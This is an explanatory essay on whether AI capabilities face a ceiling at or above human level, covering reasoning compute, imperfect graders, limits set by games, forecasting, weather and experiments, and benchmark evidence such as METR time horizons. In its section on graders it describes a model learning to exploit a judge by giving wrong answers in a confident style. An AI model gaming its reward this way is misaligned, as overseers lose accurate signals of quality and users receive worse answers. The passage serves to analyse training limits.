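Increasing the computing power a model uses to answer raises scores more than a proportional increase in reinforcement learning, at least on the benchmarks Ord examined. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, and Anthropic's first reasoning model improved at a similar rate. Tripling the length of reasoning helped about as much as ten times the reinforcement learning. But the benefit of longer reasoning depends partly on reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to use it well. In one early comparison, most of the gain from turning a base model into a reasoning model came from chains of thought about 30 times as long.

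Users pay for longer reasoning with every answer, whereas a company trains a model only once. An answer that needs 100 times as many tokens costs about 100 times as much, however many people use the model.

Repeated attempts show why the returns tend to follow the logarithm of the effort. To have an even chance of at least one success on a problem with success rate p, a model needs about 0.69/p attempts, which is 7 attempts at 10%, 69 at 1% and 693 at 0.1%. If a benchmark has equal numbers of problems at each of these levels, every tenfold increase in attempts brings the same number of further problems within reach, so the score rises in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts. The score stops rising when no problems remain, or when the remaining ones have success rates so low that nobody can pay for enough attempts.

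Sampling many attempts only helps if something can pick out the successful one. A test suite or proof checker can do this, but a user with 256 business plans has no such tool. A single long chain of thought doesn't need one if the model can recognise its own mistakes. Some models still level off well below 80% on some benchmarks.

The chess experiments point to a possible reason. Shen and colleagues' models wrote out possible continuations before choosing a move, and reinforcement learning made them consider more and better alternatives. It hardly changed how many moves ahead they looked, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves. These models had at most a billion parameters, so larger ones may learn to search deeper. But the result shows that a model can spend extra reasoning on comparing more alternatives when the problem requires looking further ahead.

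### When the grader sets the limit

Reinforcement learning for reasoning has focused mostly on mathematics and programming because their answers are easy to check. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls the usual method fundamentally limited to such tasks, and proposes learning to reason from expert demonstrations for other tasks. That would make human performance a reference point again. Another option is to have a person or an AI model judge the answers, but both make mistakes.

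Random mistakes are less harmful than one might expect. Suppose a judge accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. If the model is right with probability p, its average reward is

p × a + (1 − p) × b = b + (a − b) × p.

As long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, the average reward rises with the share of answers that are right and is highest when all of them are. A judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones therefore still pushes training in the right direction, but with a weaker signal than a perfect judge would give.

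The judge's mistakes are much worse when the model can learn to exploit them. If the judge accepts 95% of right answers but always accepts wrong answers written in a certain confident style, the model earns the most reward by giving wrong answers in that style. More training makes the model better at this, so its reward keeps rising while its answers get worse.

A judge may also fail to see a difference between two answers. Suppose it gives a competent legal argument 6 out of 10, and gives a brilliant one the same score because it can't follow the extra step in the reasoning. Training on those scores won't favour the brilliant argument. The ceiling is the level at which the judge can no longer tell better answers from worse ones. That level can be well above what the judge could produce, since many people can recognise a good novel but couldn't write one. Judges can also improve, for instance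 with more time or with tools that check individual claims.

Microsoft put a lot of work into avoiding weak graders when it prepared its training data, even in science. It removed questions without a checkable answer and problems whose official answer was probably wrong. It rewrote most multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answer, and turned proofs into questions with a definite result because grading a proof would take a stronger AI judge. For helpfulness and safety, where no exact check exists, it trained a separate specialist model and later merged its skills with those of the science and software specialists.

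### Transfer from checkable tasks

If skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to other work, weak judges would matter less. Careful planning and noticing one's own mistakes are useful in law and history as well as in mathematics. Microsoft found some transfer of this kind when adding science and mathematics problems to training improved performance on long software tasks. But training on software tasks neither helped nor harmed performance in science.

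Cheng and colleagues obtained less regular results, in which gains on the training tasks did not reliably carry over to other tasks. They trained two models from different companies on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them on programming, knowledge, planning and general abilities. Both improved at mathematics, but on many of the other tests one model got better and the other got worse. When they added 5,000 programming problems to one model's training, its programming improved, but there was no general gain across the other subjects.

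Most of these tests have definite answers, so they are only indirect evidence about work that nobody can check automatically. A better experiment would train a model only on mathematics and code, and have lawyers or historians rate its work from before and after the training without knowing which version they were reading. The raters would have the same weaknesses as any human judge, but the model would not have had a chance to learn how to exploit them.

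## Limits that belong to the task

Even with a perfect grader and unlimited training, a model can't exceed T, the best result any system could achieve on a task. T is the same for people, transformers and whatever replaces them. People reached it long ago in some simple games. In chess, machines have gone far past people towards it, and in forecasting nobody knows how far away it is. How far a model could exceed human level therefore depends on the task.

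### Games with a perfect way to play

A noughts and crosses board has fewer than 20,000 possible arrangements, and most people who play for a while learn never to lose. Two careful players always draw, and a superintelligent program would also draw against a careful player, so human level equals T in this game.

English draughts has far too many positions for anyone to learn in this way. The research group AI Impacts traces programs' progress at the game in *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*. Programs reached beginner level around 1956, and in 1994 the program Chinook drew six games against the world champion, who then withdrew because of illness. In 2007 researchers worked out how either side can force a draw from the starting position. That left no room to improve against a perfect opponent, but AI Impacts points out that a program could still get better at beating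 weaker ones. A player who always takes the safe draw wins less often than one who sets traps, so the limit depends on whether the goal is to avoid losing or to win as often as possible.

Nobody has solved chess, and players measure their strength by Elo ratings, which predict results. If A has the rating R_A and B has R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2,882, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), which adds that the record is probably higher because top players learn from programs. Today's best players are a little above 2,800. Lists that rate chess programs against one another put the strongest at roughly 3,600. If the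 two scales matched, a player at the human record could expect about three draws and 97 losses in 100 games. They match only loosely, because the programs hardly ever play people.

The Elo scale has no maximum, but the game being played limits how high a rating can go. Suppose an opponent draws one game in 50 against the best possible player and loses the rest. The best possible player then scores 99%, which corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.99/0.01), or about 800 points, and no player could have a larger lead over that opponent.

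Draws also squeeze the ratings together near the top. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, a player loses to a perfect opponent only by making a decisive mistake:

| Games with a decisive mistake | Perfect opponent's score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 10% | 55% | 35 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 3.5 |
| 0.1% | 50.05% | 0.35 |

A player who cuts decisive mistakes from 10% of games to 1% gains only about 31 rating points. Near perfect play, errors can therefore fall sharply while ratings barely rise. This is why organisers of matches between programs often start games from unbalanced positions, which produce fewer draws.

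### Forecasting and chance

In forecasting, chance takes the place of perfect play. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define for a single yes-or-no question as

b = (f − o)²,

where f is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the event's true probability is p, the expected score is

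p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

If an event has probability p and a forecaster gives it probability f, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where lower is better. As with pretraining loss, the first term comes from chance alone, and the second is zero when f equals p. Even a perfect forecaster therefore has an expected score of 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.09 for an event with a probability of 10%.

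The "true probability" depends on what the forecaster could find out. A candidate may have a 60% chance of winning given the polls, but a 90% chance given the polls and the number of people who have already voted in each district. Research can therefore lower the floor on forecasting error, but only as far as the information available before the event allows.

Early in 2026, superforecasters, who are chosen for their success in earlier forecasting tournaments, led the benchmark ForecastBench with a Brier score of 0.086, against 0.103 for the best language models (lower is better). We can't tell from these scores how much forecasts could still improve. If every event had a true probability of about 9.5% or 90.5%, 0.086 would be the best score a forecaster could expect. But Kučinskas and colleagues explain that someone who gave 71% to everything that happened and 29% to everything that didn't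 would get about the same score. If better research could have settled those questions in advance, that forecaster would be far from the limit.

Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, they argue that most of the remaining error is irreducible and that people are already close to the limit. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, usually disagrees with them but calls forecasting a great test of whether the human level is special.

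AI systems have since caught up on ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better, and rarely updated their forecasts. It also notes that an older model, GPT-4.5, made forecasts that had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, and that nobody has checked whether the current leading models copy prices too. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but both objections are reasonable.

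The forecasting site Metaculus avoids these problems by recruiting professional forecasters for each tournament and hiding their answers from the bots. Its scores compare a team of about ten leading bots with a team of ten professionals, and zero means that they did equally well:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
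| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) published the last figure on 1 December. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The bots also vary widely, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

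These results fit a ceiling near the level of the best people, but they fit equally well with bots that have just caught up and will go on to surpass them. The change from spring to summer is too small to show which is right. If the bots' score stays around zero for several seasons while the underlying models improve, that will be good evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan's view, whereas a lasting lead for the bots would refute it.

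There are some signs that forecasting can improve beyond the level of the best people. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, a result cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Skill therefore makes a large difference among humans, and there is no obvious reason why further skill would stop helping at the level of the best person. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* lists flaws in current bots that look fixable, such as being unable to read some web pages and making mistakes with probability. The best forecasters, human and AI, have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous open problems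 in mathematics, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* counts this among their failures, though some experts reply that events given a 5% chance should sometimes happen.

We can only guess how much more accurate forecasts could become. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* expects no miracles but doesn't rule out further ordinary gains. There may be more to gain on questions forecasting tournaments neglect, such as what a policy would change or what will happen in ten years.

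### Why weather forecasts run out

In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points lead to completely different outcomes. Weather is the standard example. A forecast starts from measurements that are slightly wrong, and the error grows by repeated doubling:

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d),

where e₀ is the initial error and d the doubling time. Suppose that the error doubles every two days and that a forecast is useless once its error has grown 128-fold. It then lasts 14 days. Halving the initial error adds two days, and measurements a thousand times as accurate add only about 20.

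The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this formula implies, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems. An error might, for example, take four days to spread from medium-sized systems to the largest, two days to reach the medium-sized ones from the next size down, one day from the size below that, and so on. Measuring ever smaller eddies would then extend the forecast by 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … days, which never exceeds eight. Hindustan Times puts the actual limit at about 15 days, after which forecasts for a particular day are no better than chance.

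A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that intelligence can't remove this limit on weather forecasting, because forecasters would need perfect information about the starting point. A more intelligent forecaster could still choose better places for instruments, or predict averages instead of single days, just as anyone can predict that July in London will be warmer than January.

### Problems that take too long to calculate

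Some problems are hard even though nothing about them is random or unknown. A delivery driver who has to visit 10 places and return to the start can choose among 181,440 different round trips. With 20 places there are about 6 × 10¹⁶. Some methods avoid checking every trip, but in the hardest cases every known exact method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of stops. If each extra stop doubles the work, a computer a million times as fast can handle only 20 more stops in the same time. Most computer scientists believe that no fast exact method exists for such problems, and if they are right, the limit applies to any agent.

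For a delivery company, however, a route close to the shortest is good enough. Suppose a program finds a route of 100 kilometres and proves that none is shorter than 98. Finding the shortest route may be infeasible, but even a superintelligence that found it would save the driver at most two kilometres.

In some tasks, an approximate answer is worthless. A secret key with one wrong digit won't decrypt a message, and a proof with a missing step doesn't establish its theorem. In these tasks, a better method can turn failure into success. The theory of hard problems also concerns the worst cases, but the cases people care about often have regularities that a clever solver can use.

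### Knowledge that needs new observations

In an interview with the EFF, a digital rights organisation, Narayanan gave another reason why AI may not become much better than professionals. He argued that doctors are limited by how much medical research has discovered about the body and drugs, rather than by how fast they think.

The arithmetic of a clinical trial shows how firm this limit can be. Suppose that 50% of patients recover with the old drug and 55% with the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

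7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560 patients.

Thinking harder about 50 patients cannot give researchers the same assurance as a larger trial. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years also takes five years, unless researchers find an early sign that predicts the outcome.

Thought can still reduce the number of experiments needed. An experiment with two possible outcomes can at best halve the list of possible explanations, so ten such experiments can single out one explanation among about 1,000. A researcher who tests the explanations one by one needs about 500 experiments on average. Intelligence might cut the work by a factor of 50, but not to zero. This partly reconciles Narayanan with Amodei, who expects that AI could do much better than people in biology. A doctor using today's knowledge may be near the limit even if a biologist choosing what to study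 next is very far from it.

### Whether returns to intelligence diminish

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, made a general argument from limits of this kind in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Crivello reproduces its main points in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet argued that intelligence depends on its situation, because a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. In his view, the environment is currently the bottleneck, so a better brain on its own would achieve little more. He also argued that the achievements of exceptionally clever people have not been correspondingly exceptional. In a 2012 essay, he had argued that science progresses at a steady pace although the resources devoted to it grow exponentially.

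The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that von Neumann, Newton and Einstein hardly support the point about clever people. He also scorned Chollet's appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats blind search on randomly chosen problems. The theorem is true but has little bearing on AI, because the problems people want to solve are not random.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes a narrower and more quantitative case. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. A simple model shows what that means. If every improvement leads to a further one that is g times as large, the total is

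1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

times the original improvement. Feedback that is 5 to 10 times too weak corresponds to a g between 0.1 and 0.2, which adds only 11% to 25%. At g = 1 the sum grows without limit. Naam gives rising difficulty as the reason, since ideas become harder to find and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* likewise expects friction and repeated work to increase as developers put more AI agents on a problem.

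Naam says that he could be wrong and that the data are poor. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration in September 2026. OpenAI has since disclosed the faster fall in its pretraining loss, but this doesn't refute him, because automation played only a smaller part in it.

Even if Naam is right, his argument concerns the speed of progress and doesn't establish a ceiling. For example, a blog post from CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, supposes that a machine's rate of self-improvement is proportional only to the logarithm of its intelligence, as diminishing returns in chess might suggest. Intelligence then grows like T log T, where T is time. This is barely faster than linear growth, so there is no explosion, but intelligence never levels off.

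### How wide the human range is

François Chollet's essay on intelligence explosion drew several responses, including MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). A common reply to arguments like his is that the human range is narrow and its position accidental. Chimpanzees have smaller brains made of similar parts, and no improvement in their surroundings would enable them to learn calculus, so the environment can't be the only bottleneck. Human brains must also fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, constraints that are unrelated to how well a task can be done. The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch* remarks that even Einstein would score low on a test covering all possible problems, because people are bad at most of them, such as spotting two pixels of the same colour on a screen. The essay contrasts this with an evolutionary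 view, in which intelligence is adaptation to a niche and not a single quantity that can be increased.

AI Impacts tested how narrow the human performance range is by measuring how long machines took to cross it. The figures for Go come from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and those for StarCraft and image recognition come from the group's summaries.

| Task | Part of the human range | Time to cross it | Progress after that |
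|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | about 49 years | 11 years to the best play of 2020 |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | more than 30 years | 3 years to the best play of 2020 |
| Draughts | Beginner to superhuman | about 38 years | 13 years to perfect play |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | about 20 years | not given |
| Recognising images (ImageNet) | Untrained to trained person | 3 years | not given |

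The games don't support the idea that the range of human ability is narrow. In chess, that range covers about 2,080 Elo points, nearly three times the best programs' current lead of about 720 points over the human record, although draws make the upper part of the scale look shorter than it is. The time machines took to cross the human range also depended on how much effort and computing power people put in, so language models may cross other ranges much faster. The games give more support to the idea that the position of human ability on the scale is accidental. In all three board games, machines kept improving after they passed the best people, and in draughts they stopped only at perfect play.

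### Where there is room above the best people

The room between the best people and T ranges from none to more than anyone can measure:

| Task | What limits every agent | Room above the best people |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Perfect play is a draw | None |
| Chess | Perfect play, probably a draw | Several hundred Elo points, which programs have already gained |
| Forecasting events a few months away | Chance and missing information | Uncertain, perhaps modest |
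| Weather on a given day | Growing measurement errors | Large compared with unaided people, but only up to about 15 days |
| Delivery routes | Length of the shortest route | Often a few percent compared with good software |
| Drug research | Patients, time and the need for experiments | Large in choosing what to test, small in the final trial |
| Mathematics | Difficulty of finding proofs | Very large |

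Language models have a lot of room to surpass people in mathematics because it needs no new observations, chance doesn't affect whether a proof is right, and there are always harder theorems to prove. OpenAI's results on open problems show that a better mathematician could have solved many of the problems people had left open. Much of software is similar, wherever programmers can state precisely what a program should do.

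Writing and persuasion have no agreed scale, so nobody can say how far the best people are from the limit of what is possible. Narayanan doubts that it is clear what being a better writer would mean, and he doesn't believe that any text could persuade people of something they never wanted to believe.

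## What measured performance shows

Language models have passed the best people in parts of mathematics, so there can't be a general ceiling at human level. They still misread pictures that almost anyone can read, and they fall short of people on some tasks that need judgment. Several apparent ceilings come from the tests, and progress had not slowed up to late 2026 on the main scales that have no maximum score. But even a ceiling only ten times as high as present performance would not yet be visible on those scales.

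### Where models have passed the best people

In November 2026, researchers using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about how the prime numbers are spread out. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a formal proof of a more general version, written in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step. It also mentions machine-checked progress, again with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Both problems are Millennium Problems.

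The generalized Riemann hypothesis also matters in theoretical computer science, because the guarantees for many algorithms assumed it. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that never errs if the hypothesis is true. To test a number n, a computer runs a short calculation for each whole number up to 2(log n)². For a 300-digit number, that is just under a million calculations, compared with around 10¹⁵⁰ for trying every possible divisor. Computer scientists have had another efficient test with a full proof since 2002, but Miller's is faster in theory and is now just as certain to be correct.

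Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof should be compared with the ability of the whole profession, not just its best member. People and AI worked on the proof together, so it is hard to say what a model could have done alone. OpenAI's results of October 2026 are better evidence of that, because they came from a model that had been given open problems.

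These results don't refute Cotton-Barratt's narrower claim about models that only imitate human text, because the leading models also learn from rewards. The results also don't show whether transformers have a ceiling in mathematics at some higher level.

### Where people still do better

In its November 2026 update, METR added open-ended tasks to its collection. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

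The result on test design would be more informative if we knew what share of human designs the same researchers would have accepted, since most ideas for new tests are probably poor, whether they come from people or models. Still, we would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

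Models fall below ordinary people most clearly in vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 short questions about images, from reading text to following moving objects. Its researchers chose questions that people answer easily and tried to exclude any that a model could answer from general knowledge without the image. The models they tested had consistent weaknesses on these tasks.

Kelly and colleagues at Google looked for failures on simple questions about text as well as images. Their test has 544 questions, grouped in families of four closely related questions. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Each family started from a seed question that had to be easy to explain, require no expertise and make a leading model look absurd if it failed.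 Five models from early 2026 also tried each seed question four times, and it qualified only if at least one of those 20 attempts was wrong.

The researchers then tested 18 models. The five best did almost perfectly by the usual measures, but less well when they had to be right every time:

| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right answer on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Families solved when one success in four tries was enough | 100% |
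| Families solved consistently, across repeated tries and related questions | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

Across all 18 models, the gap between the last two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Part of such a gap arises because the chance of at least one error grows with each answer. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The best models could evidently solve every family, but not reliably.

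Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols, perhaps because a model that has misread an image then reasons from the wrong facts.

The researchers deliberately collected questions that had tripped up some model, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. The comparison with people is also less exact than it looks. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that a majority of people can complete, which is a lower bar than getting all the versions right on every attempt, and people also make mistakes such as miscounting mugs. The test therefore shows a real weakness in the models but doesn't measure how far below people they are.

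### How a test can create a ceiling

The exam-style test MMLU was once the standard measure of a model's knowledge. Lee reports scores of 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answered every question correctly would lose marks on those and score about 93%. This ceiling could make scores level off a little above 90%, as they appear to be doing, even if models kept improving. Hendrycks and colleagues, who made the test, estimated that human experts would score about 90%, so the ceiling could be mistaken for a limit at human ability.

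The percentage scale would have flattened the curve even with a perfect answer key. Suppose a model's odds of answering correctly start even and triple every year. Its score rises from 50% to 75%, 90%, 96% and then 99%. The yearly gains shrink from 25 points to about 2, although the odds still triple each year.

A shortage of hard tasks makes estimates on METR's scale unstable, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6. Early in 2026, METR's longest tasks took people about 30 hours. Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing a single task could have changed that model's estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

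Automatic grading can make a model's score too low or too high. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair real software, and automated tests grade the repairs. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* notes that OpenAI found tests that rejected working repairs in many of the tasks models often failed, so scores levelled off too early. Yet METR's *Notes* report that the software's maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the repairs that passed. Scores on this benchmark could therefore plateau while models are still improving, and a high score could overstate how much of their work is usable.

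### A study of sixty benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* examined how common saturation is across 60 text-only benchmarks, selected mainly from reports that large developers published between 2022 and 2025. In the paper, a benchmark is saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the best attainable score, and stagnated if they are indistinguishable but still far from it. Stagnation could reflect a real limit on current models, whereas a saturated benchmark may simply have been solved.

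To measure saturation, they compared the best model's score with the fifth-best model's:

S = exp(−(Δ/SE)²),

where Δ is the difference between the two scores and SE is the standard error of that difference. S is 1 if the scores are equal and approaches zero as the gap grows beyond the noise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, with S of at least 0.7. In 14 of them S was at least 0.9.

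Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated, with the share rising from 43% of those less than two years old to 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but in a joint analysis of all the factors, age and a small number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, though only four of the benchmarks had secret questions. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

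The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. They used the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. If a test has 10,000 questions and the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, their method treats it as having 100 questions, which gives an S of 0.82 and makes the test highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions counted, S is practically zero. When the researchers tried the full number, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in their original saturation band (out of five).

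The formula also uses only the gap between models' scores and the uncertainty in that gap, and it treats the best score so far as the best possible score. A benchmark on which five models all scored 30% would therefore count as highly saturated. The study shows that many benchmarks no longer separate the leading models, but not that models have mastered 29 tests or reached a limit on them.

### Scales without a top

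METR's time horizon has no maximum, which makes it more useful for studying ceilings. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate at different task lengths and reads the time horizon off that curve. Lee reports the earlier figures below. The latest is from The Information, as reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), and is based on the longer tasks that METR added in November.

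| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week |

From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every 7 months, a factor of 3.3 a year. The November update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, a factor of ten a year, so progress on this scale has sped up.

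The individual figures are rough. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimates for the rest. The change still narrowed the uncertainty, with the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 falling from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that collection.

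A horizon of a week also does not mean that a model can replace an employee for a week. The people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and would be faster if they knew the project. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin stresses other differences from real work that METR had itself listed. A program can score every task, models don't have to deal with other people, and few tasks carry a severe penalty for a mistake. These differences affect what the horizon means for ordinary work, but a fixed set of artificial tasks could still reveal a slowdown in progress.

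Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checked how well each predicted later data. They found strong evidence of acceleration on the first three measures. The best description was one straight line for non-reasoning models and another for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

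Progress on WeirdML V2 did not accelerate, and a single straight line fitted it best. In that test a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures on which progress did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and other abilities may not have accelerated. The analysis could distinguish steady from faster progress, but it could not estimate where progress would end because none of the eight curves had a ceiling.

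The choice of scale affects all such comparisons. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that nobody has a measure on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree does for temperature. METR's results rise exponentially when measured in hours and in roughly a straight line when measured in doublings. Someone who considers a doubling from two weeks to four a bigger achievement than one from two minutes to four would see acceleration even in the straight line. Anyone who claims that progress is slowing therefore has to specify the scale.

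### Inside Anthropic

Public results cover only released models. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the data included unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. The researchers found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

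Overall, METR considers a doubling likely for well-defined tasks, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which left out the newest models, was 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change, and it attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI use in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

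Infobae also lists METR's reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considers this very weak evidence. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

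METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or new methods would stop progress within 12 months. This is the most direct evidence against a ceiling close to present performance, because METR could look at models and training results that the public can't see. However, METR's view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work. The finding is also hard to check, because the published report leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, and Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details would have given other developers a roadmap for going faster.

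### Much shorter horizons in daily work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that charts like METR's greatly overstate what models can do in real research. OpenAI and Google have published how often their models succeed at work that their own staff give them. Naam calculates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam allowed for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on capability scores and METR's data are much longer, at roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times Naam's figure) and six hours for Google (41 times).

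METR had expected a gap. It estimated that an expert who already knows a project may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR hires, so the same job counts as a much shorter task inside a company. A full factor of ten would still leave a gap of three to four times. METR has also found that models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it, which could explain some or all of the remaining gap.

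Naam's stronger point is that the gap is widening, which means that progress on tidy tasks is carrying over only partly to ordinary work. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. A constant fourfold gap would matter little in the long run, because with horizons growing tenfold a year it amounts to a delay of about seven months.

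Another possible explanation is that staff may give better models harder work of the same length, which would hold down the success rate. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by giving each new model the same sample of old requests and having staff grade the results without knowing which model produced them. Even if Naam is right, a horizon that grows slowly from 16 minutes is not evidence of a ceiling.

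### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

Growth towards a ceiling looks almost exactly like growth without one until it is well advanced. In the simplest model, logistic growth, a quantity y rises towards a ceiling K according to

dy/dt = r y (1 − y/K).

Dividing by y gives the relative growth rate, r(1 − y/K). When y is a hundredth of K, this rate is 1% below r, the rate for exponential growth. At a tenth of K it is 10% below r, and it doesn't fall to half of r until y reaches half of K.

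Suppose that the time horizon is now 40 hours and that r corresponds to a doubling every 3.6 months. With a ceiling of 400 hours, the doubling time at this moment would be 4 months. Nobody could detect that difference with measurements as uncertain as METR's. The three possible futures separate only gradually:

| Months from now | No ceiling | Ceiling of 4,000 hours | Ceiling of 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
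| 0 | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 3.6 | 80 | 79 | 73 |
| 7.2 | 160 | 155 | 123 |
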